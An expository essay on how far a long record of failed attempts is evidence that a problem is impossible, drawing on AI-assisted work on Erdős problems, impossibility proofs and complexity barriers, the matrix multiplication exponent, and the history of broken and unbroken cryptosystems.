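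Fame has the opposite effect, because problems often become famous by staying unsolved. In the example of the 100 problems, suppose a problem becomes famous only if it is still open after 30 years. By then about 1.4 easy problems and 9 hard ones remain. Hard problems make up 10% of the original list but about 87% of the famous ones, so anyone who judges open problems in general by the famous ones will be too pessimistic. djbinder's ranking by mentions in papers probably has some of this bias, since an old problem has had more time to collect mentions. That would make it more striking that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months.

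People also forget solutions. According to Quanta Magazine, on Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto posted online a proof of Erdős problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from an AI model. They believed it was the first time a language model had settled an open Erdős problem entirely on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper.

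Scientific American reports that AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column in the months after October 2025, mostly by searching the literature. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Sawhney and Sellke note that mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on problems that already had published solutions. Anyone counting those failures would have taken them as evidence that the problems were hard or even impossible, although someone had already solved them.

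### Which problems people try

Teams choose problems they think they can solve, which makes their failures more informative. Suppose that if a problem is solvable, a team assigned to it at random has a 2% chance of solving it, and a team that chose it because they had an idea has a 20% chance. The first team's failure raises the odds that the problem is unsolvable by only 2%, but the second team's raises them by 25%. An observer who treats both teams as average will learn too little from the second team's failure. This reasoning requires 20% to be the team's real chance, and people who volunteer for hard problems may well overrate their ideas.

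Ambitious people avoid problems with a reputation for being hopeless, so those problems stay open. Each further year without a solution seems to confirm the reputation, and the problems come to seem harder than anyone has shown them to be.

The Erdős problems are a good test of how much it matters which problems and failures get counted. Erdős posed his questions in more than 1,000 papers and many letters. Bloom began collecting them in early 2023 because, as he told Quanta Magazine, he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten. Even after he let visitors comment in August 2025, a problem might attract only one comment, perhaps about how hard it looked.

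Many of these problems, then, were "open for 50 years" because they were neglected. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports Tao's warning that such a problem didn't necessarily resist half a century of human effort, and that probably nobody had really tried to solve it. Bloom also writes in the benchmark paper that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure until his website popularised them, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Barreto and Price settled problem 728, a question about divisibility, with GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, and Liu puts it in this group.

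These early successes are therefore weak evidence against the pessimists. Few experts had failed at these problems, so the solutions can't show that expert failure means little. Bloom names three clear exceptions: the unit distance conjecture and problems 146 and 183, from the theory of networks. All three were famous in their fields, and specialists had published many papers and partial results on them. Those three solutions are better evidence that experts can fail for decades at a solvable problem than dozens of solutions to neglected problems would be.

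The choice of targets also affects AI success rates. Adamczewski explains that DeepMind's researchers started with 2,649 integer-sequence conjectures and kept 500, partly because these looked like good candidates for automated proof. Language models would probably have solved a smaller share of the full collection.

AI may soon change which problems people try, too. Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped working on them because, with AI solving them, "there is no point anymore". If many others stop too, some problems may go unsolved by humans between now and 2040 because no human tried them.

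### Failures that nobody reports

Mathematicians rarely publish an attempt that went nowhere. In *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, written the day after OpenAI's October release, Häggström (2026) recalled working hard in the 1990s and early 2000s on several of the newly solved problems, without success. These problems belong to percolation theory, which studies how connected paths form in random networks. An outsider who counted only published attempts would have missed most such work. When human failures go uncounted, a problem looks less thoroughly tested than it is, and therefore easier.

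Partial successes can also be overlooked. When OpenAI announced ten results on 1 August 2026, it said the problems had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. It later corrected the announcement, mainly because of two of the results, according to Il Foglio's *What can we learn from Astra's results on the ten maths problems?* (2026). One was about how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University pointed out that a key step of the proof had appeared in a 2016 paper by Miller and Henry Cohn.

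Unreported failures distort the apparent success rate of AI systems. Tao noted in January that a company has little reason to announce that its tool made no progress on a problem, and that such news spreads less than news of a success. OpenAI's ten results drew this objection at once, because the company called them "a selection" in its announcement and didn't disclose how many problems it had tried or how much the failures had cost. In Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, the computer scientist Senén Barro compares this to a lottery winner who reports winning €20,000 with a €20 ticket. The win is less impressive if the winner had bought €5,000 worth of tickets.

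OpenAI's Noam Brown mentioned failed attempts on other problems, including the Millennium Prize Problems. A journalist at the newsletter Understanding AI cited this in a discussion with readers and guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. Ten successes would then mean at least 200 attempts, and 1,000 if the rate was 1%.

Adamczewski and Bloom's extra experiments give an idea of how much counting only successes can understate the cost. They reported every attempt, and the total came to more than $220,000. If they had announced only the five conjectures that GPT-6 Astra solved, one of which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", and the cheapest successful run on each, the reported cost would have been about $1,600.

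Barro accepts that the objection doesn't affect the proofs. If someone had argued that decades of failure meant those ten problems were impossible, the ten solutions refute the argument, however many other problems OpenAI tried. The number of attempts matters for predicting whether the model will solve the next problem. Suppose a company's announcements suggest that its model solves half of all solvable problems, but the real figure is 5%. People will be too hopeful before the model tries a new problem, and they will read too much into a failure. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the problem was unsolvable will raise that to 18% after the model fails, when the real rate justifies only 10.5%.

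Fixing the list of problems in advance prevents anyone from dropping the failures afterwards. Fixing the effort spent on each problem matters too. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Navier–Stokes problem, far more than on the average result in October. A success at that price isn't comparable to a failure after three hours, and a success rate that mixes them is hard to apply. OpenAI published the number of problems it tried in October, which addressed the main complaint about August. But Leech and colleagues note that one of the most important results, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, didn't come from the standard procedure and probably took much more computing.

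The cleanest design uses only problems known to have solutions. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes First Proof, a project that collects research problems from mathematicians who have solved them but never posted the answers online. An AI system's failure on one of these problems can't be due to the lack of a solution, so the project directly estimates q, the chance of success on a solvable problem. For seven of the ten problems in the second batch, at least one of four AI systems produced an acceptable solution. With only ten problems, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 90%. The problems also had short proofs, so the figure can't be applied to famous conjectures.

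Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes a list of problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. AI systems had solved 3 of the 50 problems by August, according to Understanding AI. But Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the kind the test requires, so some of the failures were certain from the start.

### Flight or perpetual motion

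People arguing about whether a problem is hopeless often choose examples because of how they turned out. Optimists mention powered flight, while pessimists mention perpetual motion machines, which inventors have tried to build for centuries and which the conservation of energy rules out.

Even a real historical list can mislead in this way. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion, trisecting the angle, doubling the cube or squaring the circle. All four turned out to be impossible, although mathematicians didn't prove this for the three geometrical problems until the nineteenth century. But the Academy chose these problems because they attracted worthless submissions that it was tired of reading, so four out of four is not a base rate for unsolved problems in general. The list left out Fermat's last theorem, which was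 already more than a century old and is provable.

The remedy is to choose the reference class before looking at outcomes, or at least by rules that don't depend on them. One workable procedure has five steps.

1. Write down exactly what would count as solving the present problem, and by what date.
2. List the features that someone could know before the outcome, such as the field, the number of serious attempts and whether a solution would have to cover every possible case. Leave out anything that only the solution revealed.
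3. Find a list that somebody drew up earlier for another purpose, or write a rule precise enough that two people applying it separately would collect the same problems.
4. Count every problem in the class over a fixed period, including those that are still open or whose status is disputed.
5. Repeat this with two or three reasonable classes and report the whole range of answers.

The second step would already have let a careful observer in 1900 put flight and perpetual motion in different classes, without knowing how either would end. Birds could fly, and Otto Lilienthal had made around 2,000 glides before he died in a crash in 1896, but nobody had ever seen an animal or a machine that ran without a source of energy.

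The last step matters because success rates can vary widely. In 2026, an AI system's chance of solving a research problem was 1% or 2% on the Erdős problems in January, 3% on Bloom's hardest, 6% on Epoch AI's list, 30% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the integer sequences and 70% for the four systems together on First Proof. The models, budgets and problems all differed, and someone could support very different conclusions by quoting only one of these figures. Bloom's list is the closest match for a famous conjecture that many specialists have attempted.

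Choosing which problems to count always requires judgement. A narrower class resembles the present problem more closely but has fewer members. If a problem's five closest relatives each had a 45% chance of being solved, all five would still remain unsolved one time in twenty. For a hundred relatives to all remain unsolved that often, each one's chance of being solved would have to be only 3%, but few problems have a hundred close relatives.

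Hindsight is also hard to keep out of how problems are classified. The question "Does something in nature already do this?" may seem sensible because it separates flight from perpetual motion. But it would have counted against radio, since no animal communicates by radio. People can test such a rule fairly only on problems that are still open, by recording each problem's class and forecast now and checking them years later.

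## Impossibility proofs and barriers to known methods

Base rates and runs of failures can only change the odds that a problem is impossible. A proof of impossibility rules out every possible attempt under its exact assumptions, including attempts nobody has thought of. But the practical problem may not require all of those assumptions.

People can be right that a problem is impossible long before anyone proves it. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, take an example from a book by David Richeson. For a long time mathematicians "knew" that nobody could trisect every angle with compass and straightedge, but they had no proof and did not know what an impossibility proof would look like.

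### Circles, quintics and parallel lines

Squaring a circle means constructing, with compass and unmarked straightedge, a square of the same area. Quanta Magazine traces the proof that this is impossible. In the seventeenth century René Descartes worked out which lengths these tools can produce, namely those we can write using whole numbers, the four operations of arithmetic and square roots. In 1837 Wantzel showed that any such length must be a root of a polynomial that can't be factored and whose degree is a power of 2. Doubling a cube is impossible because it requires the cube root of 2, which is a root of x³ − 2, a polynomial of degree 3. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π isn't a root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients, which ruled out squaring the circle.

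In 1775, 107 years before Lindemann proved that squaring the circle is impossible, the Paris Academy refused to consider further attempts. It explained that in more than seventy years, nobody who sent in a solution had understood the problems, and that their methods couldn't have worked even if a solution existed. By this account, each attempt had almost no chance of success, so the failures were almost no evidence of impossibility.

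For 2,000 years nobody had constructed a regular polygon with seven sides, or one with 17, with straightedge and compass. In 1796 Carl Friedrich Gauss proved that the 17-sided polygon is possible, and Wantzel later proved that the seven-sided one isn't. The relevant polynomial has degree 8 for the 17-sided polygon and degree 3 for the seven-sided one, and a construction is possible only if the degree is a power of 2. Geometers who knew only that both constructions had defeated everyone could not have told which one was possible.

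By 1545 mathematicians had formulas for equations up to the fourth degree, using only arithmetic and roots such as square roots and cube roots. They then spent nearly three centuries looking for a similar formula for the general quintic, the equation of the fifth degree. Around 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange found out why the usual method failed. It replaces a third- or fourth-degree equation with an easier one, but it turns a fifth-degree equation into one of the sixth degree. His explanation did not rule out other methods. Paolo Ruffini later gave an incomplete argument that no such formula exists, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel went further and proved that no formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every fifth-degree equation.

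The parallel postulate is Euclid's assumption that, in effect, exactly one line through a given point runs parallel to a given line. For about 2,000 years, geometers tried to derive it from Euclid's other assumptions. Around 1830, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky published a geometry that keeps those other assumptions but allows many parallels through a point. In 1868, Eugenio Beltrami showed that this geometry is as free of contradictions as Euclid's. If the postulate could be derived from the other assumptions, the new geometry would contradict itself, so no such derivation exists.

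The details of some of these failures were better evidence than the number of failures. In 1733 Giovanni Saccheri assumed that the parallel postulate was false and looked for a contradiction. He derived many theorems of what we now call non-Euclidean geometry, but rejected them because they conflicted with his idea of a straight line. Each theorem he derived without reaching a real contradiction gave him more reason to suspect that there wasn't one.

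### Perpetual motion

A perpetual motion machine would do useful work forever without a source of energy. Nobody can rule out such a machine by mathematics alone, because whether one can exist is a question about the physical world. Physicists instead took the failure of these machines as a premise and tested its consequences.

In 1586 Simon Stevin imagined a loop of beads hanging over a wedge. He assumed the loop couldn't go round forever by itself, so the weights on the two slopes must balance, and from this he derived the correct force needed to hold an object on a slope. In 1824 Sadi Carnot used the same premise to find an upper limit on the efficiency of steam engines. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much heat a given amount of mechanical work produces and got similar figures from quite different set-ups, as we would expect if energy only changes form.

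By then physicists had much stronger evidence than the record of failed inventors. Many of those inventors had no real chance of success, whereas if the law of conservation of energy were false, calculations based on it would probably have given wrong results somewhere. Unlike Lindemann's theorem, the law could still turn out to be false. But an inventor can't get round it by relaxing a requirement, because the purpose of the machine is to get work without a source of energy.

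### A true theorem and an open problem

In many other cases, people can relax a requirement. Suppose several computers hold copies of a bank's records and must agree on whether a payment went through. Each starts with a yes or no vote, and they exchange messages. No two may decide differently, at least one computer must have voted for the decision, and every computer that is still running must eventually decide.

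In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson published a proof that no deterministic protocol can guarantee that a group of computers will reach agreement if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one computer might crash. The other computers can't distinguish a crashed machine from a slow one. If they wait for its vote, they may wait forever, and if they go ahead without it, it may already have decided differently.

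The proof turns this into a way to keep the computers undecided.

1. Start with every computer voting no, and change the votes to yes one at a time. The outcome has to switch from no to yes at some point, because of one computer's vote. If that computer might crash before sending any messages, the votes alone don't fix the outcome, so both decisions are still possible.
2. From any situation in which both decisions are possible, there is an order of delivering the messages that leads to another such situation. It may mean holding one message back for a while, but never forever.
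3. Repeating the second step gives a run in which every message arrives and nobody ever decides.

Michael Ben-Or had described a way round this in 1983, when the theorem was already circulating. In his protocol the computers compare votes in rounds, and those that see no clear majority toss a coin to choose their next vote. The protocol never produces a disagreement, and it works as long as fewer than half of the computers crash. It could in principle run forever, but the probability that enough coins never match is zero. In a simplified example where three computers finish as soon as their three coins match, they have a one-in-four chance of finishing in each round, and the chance that they are still running after 50 rounds is below one in a million.

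Many real databases instead use protocols such as Paxos and Raft. These also never allow a disagreement, but they guarantee a decision only once messages start arriving reasonably promptly, as they usually do in a data centre. Cloud services use such protocols routinely, even though the 1985 theorem still holds.

An impossibility theorem rules out solving a practical problem only if that problem needs the requirements the theorem uses. Quanta Magazine describes an example from politics. Some American states require compact voting districts, and one common measure of compactness is 4π times a district's area divided by the square of its perimeter, which gives a circle a score of 1. Another measure, the efficiency gap, shows whether a map wastes more of one party's votes than of the other's. In 2018 Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon proved that mapmakers can't always meet certain targets for both.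 Their theorem requires the targets to be achievable for every possible distribution of voters, but someone drawing a map for Ohio only has to meet them for Ohio's voters.

| What nobody can do | Requirement the theorem uses | What people can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trisect every angle | The straightedge has no marks | Use a ruler with two marks, as Archimedes did |
| Solve every quintic with a formula | The answer is exact and uses only arithmetic and roots | Compute the answer to as many decimals as they need |
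| Guarantee that computers agree | Fixed rules and no limit on delays | Toss coins, or wait for the network to recover |
| Always draw compact and fair districts | The method works for every distribution of voters | Look for a good map of one particular state |

Sometimes the requirement is essential. The computers that fly an aircraft may have to agree within a few thousandths of a second, so a protocol that only guarantees eventual agreement is no use. Engineers can then buy hardware that limits the delays, so that a different assumption of the theorem no longer holds. Theorems about robust classifiers and about filtering the outputs of language models need the same check.

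### Three barriers around P versus NP

A *barrier* is a proof that a family of methods can't solve a problem. Other methods may still solve it. Gasarch distinguishes such proofs from informal remarks in papers that "our methods cannot be extended", which may only mean that the writers couldn't see how to extend them.

P versus NP has the best-known barriers. On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow illustrates the problem with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group by looking at its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group. Most researchers believe that no fast method exists. Since 1975, researchers have proved that three kinds of argument can't establish this, although the second result depends on an assumption from cryptography.

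**Relativisation (1975).** An *oracle* is an imaginary box that instantly answers any question of some fixed type. Many proofs about computation still work if every computer can use the same oracle, because they rely only on running programs and comparing the results, not on how the programs work inside. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them differ. A proof that works with every oracle would give the same answer for both, so no such proof can settle whether P equals NP.

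In "Natural Proofs" (1994), Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich studied proofs that some function cannot be computed by any small circuit (a network of simple logic gates). Most of these proofs rely on a property that a large share of all functions have, that no function with a small circuit has, and that a computer can test for efficiently. Cryptographers believe that some small circuits compute functions that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. If they are right, no such property exists. The barrier therefore depends on a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that some computation is infeasible.

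**Algebrisation (2008).** Around 1990 researchers found proofs that get past the first barrier by turning logical formulas into polynomials. Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson gave the computers stronger oracles, which also answer questions about polynomials, and found that the newer proofs still work. P equals NP with some of these oracles but not with others, so this technique isn't enough to settle the question either.

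A barrier also changes how much we can learn from earlier failures about whether a problem is solvable. In the example of 500 teams that shared one approach, their failures raised an observer's probability that the problem was unsolvable from 10% to 18%. If somebody then proves a barrier against that approach, and the barrier was just as likely to exist for a solvable problem as for an unsolvable one, the observer should go back to 10%, because the teams would have failed either way.

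Barriers can save a lot of effort. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public project that set AI agents to work on P versus NP on 22 November. After about twenty hours the project had 457 machine-checked lemmas, most of them small steps or known facts. One group of agents compares each new approach with the three barriers. However, an agent decides whether a barrier applies, and the proof checker doesn't verify that decision, so a mistake could rule out a good approach.

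Computer scientists also use the word "barrier" more loosely, for results of the form "anyone who could do A could also do B", where B looks hopeless. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) describes a case where such a result misled people. Ryan Williams had shown that an algorithm even slightly faster than trying every possibility would lead to new proofs that some functions need large circuits. Nobody knew how to produce such proofs, so researchers assumed the algorithms were out of reach. Many treated the theorem as a reason not to look for them, though it was also a possible route to the proofs. Then OpenAI and Anthropic found the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which led to a result about circuits that no earlier technique could reach.

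### The proofs that VP differs from VNP

In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant proposed an algebraic version of P versus NP that looked easier. It compares two formulas for a square table of numbers. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each formula has about 2.4 × 10^18 terms. The minus signs allow a shortcut that finds the determinant in a few thousand steps, but the best known methods for the permanent take roughly 2^n steps for an n-by-n table.

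Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, explain the two classes that the conjecture says are different. An algebraic circuit builds a polynomial by adding and multiplying, and can reuse intermediate results. VP contains the families of polynomials that have reasonably small circuits, including the determinant. VNP also contains certain enormous sums of such polynomials, including the permanent. The conjecture amounts to the claim that the size of any circuit for the permanent of an n × n matrix must grow faster than any fixed power of n.

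Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs about four hours apart on 23 November 2026. Anthropic's proof shows that the circuit must have size at least about 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3), and OpenAI's gives the same expression with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any power of n, but only slightly. If we take logarithms to base 2 and ignore an unknown constant, Anthropic's bound exceeds n³ only for tables with more than 2^27 (about 134 million) rows. The permanent may require a far larger circuit than either bound implies.

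According to Aaronson, both proofs use an elaborate kind of compression and then *diagonalisation*, the method Alan Turing used in 1936 to show that no program can always tell whether another program will stop. Diagonalisation constructs something that differs from every candidate in at least one place. Aaronson thinks this step should get the proofs past the natural-proofs barrier, because that barrier applies to arguments based on a property that many functions share, whereas a diagonal argument constructs one particular function that no small circuit can compute.

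Diagonalisation is also the standard example of a method that works with any oracle, so relativisation might seem the greater obstacle. Aaronson expected that someone could explain how the proofs avoid an algebraic form of that barrier, but he couldn't yet do so himself. A reader asked whether one exists. Researchers also hadn't settled whether a natural-proofs barrier applies to algebraic circuits, so the proofs may have had fewer obstacles to avoid than a proof of P ≠ NP would.

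The best-developed plan for proving VP ≠ VNP was Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni's Geometric Complexity Theory, which uses advanced geometry and the mathematics of symmetry. Neither proof uses it, so slow progress on that programme was a poor guide to whether the conjecture was within reach. Tom Gur of Cambridge said the new work goes far beyond earlier techniques, according to New Scientist reporting relayed in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). Varun Kanade of Oxford added that P versus NP itself still needs new methods. An algebraic circuit can only add and multiply, and it must produce the right polynomial. P versus NP concerns ordinary programs, which can also inspect individual digits and branch on them, so a proof has many more possible shortcuts to rule out.

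### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication is the best test of these ideas because we now know both the limit of the old methods and the true limit. The school method multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices with eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen did it with seven. Splitting a large matrix into quarters, and those into quarters again, saves one multiplication in eight at every level. For n-by-n matrices, the total then grows like n^2.81 instead of n³. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. It is at least 2 because the answer has n² entries.

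| Date | Lowest exponent proved possible |
|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 |
| 2024 | 2.3713 |
| August 2026 | 2.3712 |
| September 2026 | 2.258 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 |

Between 1990 and 2024 the record fell by 0.004. It reached 2.25 two years later, which would have taken about a thousand years at the earlier pace.

The slow improvements came from Strassen's *laser method*. Roughly, the method takes an algebraic identity that needs little computation, multiplies it by itself many times, and discards terms until separate matrix products remain. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved limits on this method. *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry on a website of open problems, summarises their results. The usual analysis, starting from the identity behind Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd's 1990 record, can't bring the exponent below 2.3725, and broad generalisations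 can't bring it below about 2.3078.

The 2024 record is already below the limit of 2.3725. Researchers got past it by treating the parts of the identity less symmetrically, which the limit didn't cover, but the gain was tiny. In 2018 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams proved a limit above 2 for a much wider family of methods built on similar identities. *Limits on Matrix Multiplication* (2018) discusses their paper. By 2021 the leading method was at "the end of the line", according to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021).

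Many researchers still expected the true exponent to be 2. The barriers did not rule this out, because they applied only to particular methods, but there was little positive evidence for it. Quanta Magazine's article attributed opinions on the matter to a sense of how the world should be.

OpenAI's method started from polynomials instead. Multiplying two polynomials with three coefficients each takes nine multiplications by hand, but five are enough if one evaluates both polynomials at five points, multiplies the five pairs of values, and works out the product from the results. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains how this saving carries over to matrices. The proof exchanges polynomial products of some sizes for products of other sizes until it reaches the simplest kind, a single number times a list of numbers. This is also the simplest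 kind of matrix product, and the proof builds large matrix products from many of them.

The proof is 13 pages long and doesn't construct an algorithm. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) traces one of its central steps to earlier work, including some of Strassen's ideas and a Fourier transform that Henry Cohn and Christopher Umans had used. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) then rederived the result with a variant of a tool from Coppersmith and Winograd. Another version, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), gives an explicit algorithm, but the constants in its running time are too large for it to be usable. As with Landau–Siegel zeros, many of the techniques had been available for decades.

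By 22 October, Amanov and colleagues had proved that no combination of the ingredients in their version of the proof can get below 9/4 (2.25). This new barrier might have been like the ones at 2.3725 and 2.3078, which somebody eventually got past with a different method, or 9/4 might have been the true exponent. Fortnow and Gasarch recall thinking that 2.37117 was too ugly a number to be optimal and that 2.25 was pretty enough. If nobody had improved it for a while, "perhaps 23 days or 35 days given current AI", that would have suggested that 2.25 was optimal, but it hadn't occurred to them that anyone would prove that it was.

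OpenAI published a lower bound of 9/4 on 24 November, 53 days after publishing the upper bound. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the 111-page argument. If some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it repeatedly to shrink a certain kind of network, which tests whether all the words in a list are different. The repeated shrinking would take these networks below the minimum size set by a separate theorem, so no such algorithm exists.

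The proof shows that multiplying two n-by-n tables takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions, even if additions are not counted. An older bound by Markus Bläser is about 2.5n². With 1,000 rows, the new bound is about 2.8 million, only slightly more than Bläser's 2.5 million. With a million rows, it is more than six times Bläser's, and the ratio grows with n.

Researchers had been trying to reach an exponent of 2 since 1969, and we now know that this was impossible. They had also been stuck near 2.37 for more than three decades, but it would have been wrong to infer that the true exponent was about 2.37. An observer in 2025 had good reason to distrust that inference, because the barriers already explained why the usual methods had stalled. The barriers also made the failure to reach 2 only weak evidence that 2 was impossible, since those methods would have stalled well above 2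 whether the true exponent was 2 or 2.25.

We should also check the lower bound for unnecessary requirements. It applies to square tables, and other shapes can be easier to multiply. For example, Amanov and colleagues show that multiplying an n²-by-n table by an n-by-n² table takes only about n⁴ operations, which is close to the minimum because the answer has n⁴ entries. The theorem also describes how the number of operations grows with size, while engineers often care about speed at one size on one chip. In 2025 Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training the Gemini models. According to an announcement that METR quotes, this made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

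## Cryptography: codes trusted because nobody has broken them

Cryptographers would most like to have a result like the lower bound on matrix multiplication. A proof that no attacker with realistic computing power can break a code would settle whether that code is secure. For nearly every code in daily use, they have no such proof. Banks, browsers and messaging apps rely on these codes because able people have tried to break them and failed.

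The best-known exception is the one-time pad, which combines each message with a random key of the same length. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that an eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the message except its length, even with unlimited computing power. But the two sides must first share as much secret key as they will ever send in messages, which is impractical for someone visiting a website. With a shorter key, an attacker could in principle break the code by trying every possible key, so its designers can only hope that breaking it is fundamentally hard.

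That hope is a hardness assumption. RSA, a system from 1977 that still protects much of the internet, relies on the assumption that nobody can quickly find the prime factors of a very large number. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is easy, but finding 83 and 97 from 8,051 takes some searching, and the search becomes enormous when the primes have hundreds of digits. benwr (2026) points out in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* that basically no problems have been proved hard in the way cryptography needs. Even a proof that P differs from NP would only show that some problems are hard in the worst case, while a code needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find.

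Newer systems use other assumptions, because a large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly. One is that a problem called learning with errors is hard. Suppose somebody hides a list of secret numbers in a long set of equations. If the equations are exact, school algebra recovers the numbers. If each equation is slightly wrong on purpose, the errors pile up and the algebra fails. *TAPAS* (2025) gives the usual reason for trusting that this problem is hard, which is that nobody knows an efficient way to solve it on an ordinary or quantum computer.

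Most theorems that cryptographers prove about their systems have the form "anyone who could break this system could also solve that problem". Every failed attempt on one famous problem is therefore evidence that all the systems built on it are secure, though one successful attempt could make them all insecure.

### Making failed attacks count

A run of failures is strong evidence only if each attempt had a reasonable chance of working. Cryptographers have developed several practices that raise this chance or help them estimate it.

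Cryptographers publish their designs. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The MIFARE Classic chip, however, found in many transport and door cards, used a secret cipher from 1994. Researchers worked out the design in 2007 and 2008 and were soon recovering keys in seconds. The cipher's 14 years of survival had been poor evidence of security, because hardly anyone had been able to attack it.

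Cryptographers hold open competitions, in which each team has a motive to break its rivals' designs. In 1997 the US standards agency, NIST, asked for a new cipher. Cryptographers spent about two years attacking the 15 candidates, and the winner became the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES, in 2001.

Cryptographers also attack weakened versions of a cipher. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds. Almost any attack on all ten will fail, so another failure adds little information. An attack on six or seven rounds may succeed, and the number of rounds left is a rough safety margin. They had attacks on seven rounds by 2000, and in 2026 they were still at seven.

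For RSA, the equivalent is a series of challenge numbers to factor, some with cash prizes.

| Year | Digits in the challenge number factored |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 129 |
| 1999 | 155 |
| 2009 | 232 |
| 2020 | 250 |

A common RSA key size today is 617 digits. At the pace in the table, about 4.7 digits a year, the record would reach it near the end of the century. That forecast depends on nobody finding a much better method. In 1977, *Scientific American* published the 129-digit number with a $100 prize and an estimate that factoring it would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers factored it in 1994, mainly because mathematicians had invented faster methods.

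Forecasters can also be too gloomy. Schneier on Security's *The Cryptopocalypse* (2013) discussed a conference talk warning that RSA might soon be broken, after rapid progress on a related problem. Nobody has published such a break in the 13 years since.

### The broken and the unbroken

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first public-key systems in 1978. In such a system, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the owner of the matching private key can read it. Theirs used the *knapsack problem*, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total.

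In a small example, the owner starts with the private list 2, 3, 7, 14, in which every number is larger than the sum of those before it. This makes it easy to find which numbers add up to a given total, by working down from the largest. The owner then multiplies each number by 10 and keeps the remainder after division by 27, which gives the public list 20, 3, 16, 5. To pick out the first and third numbers, a sender sends their total, 36. The owner multiplies 36 by 19, which undoes the multiplication by 10, and takes the remainder after division by 27. The result is 9, which can only be 2 + 7. An eavesdropper has to work with the scrambled public list, and with a hundred numbers there would be about 10^30 combinations to try.

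The system seemed secure because the general knapsack problem is NP-hard, but it used only disguised easy cases. In 1982, Adi Shamir showed that the disguise left enough of a pattern in the public list for an attacker to recover an equivalent easy list without solving the general problem. Merkle had offered $1,000 for breaking a version that repeated the disguise several times, and Ernest Brickell won it in 1984.

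SIKE fell even more suddenly. It was a candidate in a later NIST competition for quantum-resistant codes, and its underlying method dated from 2011. On 5 July 2022 NIST moved it into the fourth round. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that broke it completely in an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The best general attacks had barely improved in 11 years, and many people had taken that as a good sign. As with Landau–Siegel zeros, the tool that Castryck and Decru used had been in print for decades. It was a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, in a branch of geometry that few cryptographers knew.

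| System | Published | First practical public break | Years survived | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle–Hellman | 1978 | 1982 | 4 | Very little |
| MD5 | 1992 | 2004 | 12 | Partial attacks by 1996 |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | 2017 | 22 | Theoretical attack in 2005 |
| Rainbow | 2005 | 2022 | 17 | Better attacks from 2020 |
| SIKE's method | 2011 | 2022 | 11 | Attacks on unusual variants from 2017 |
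| AES | 1998 | None | 28 so far | Seven of ten rounds since 2000 |
| RSA with large keys | 1977 | None | 49 so far | Slowly growing factoring records |

MD5 and SHA-1 compute short fingerprints of files, and breaking them means finding two files with the same fingerprint. Rainbow was a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message.

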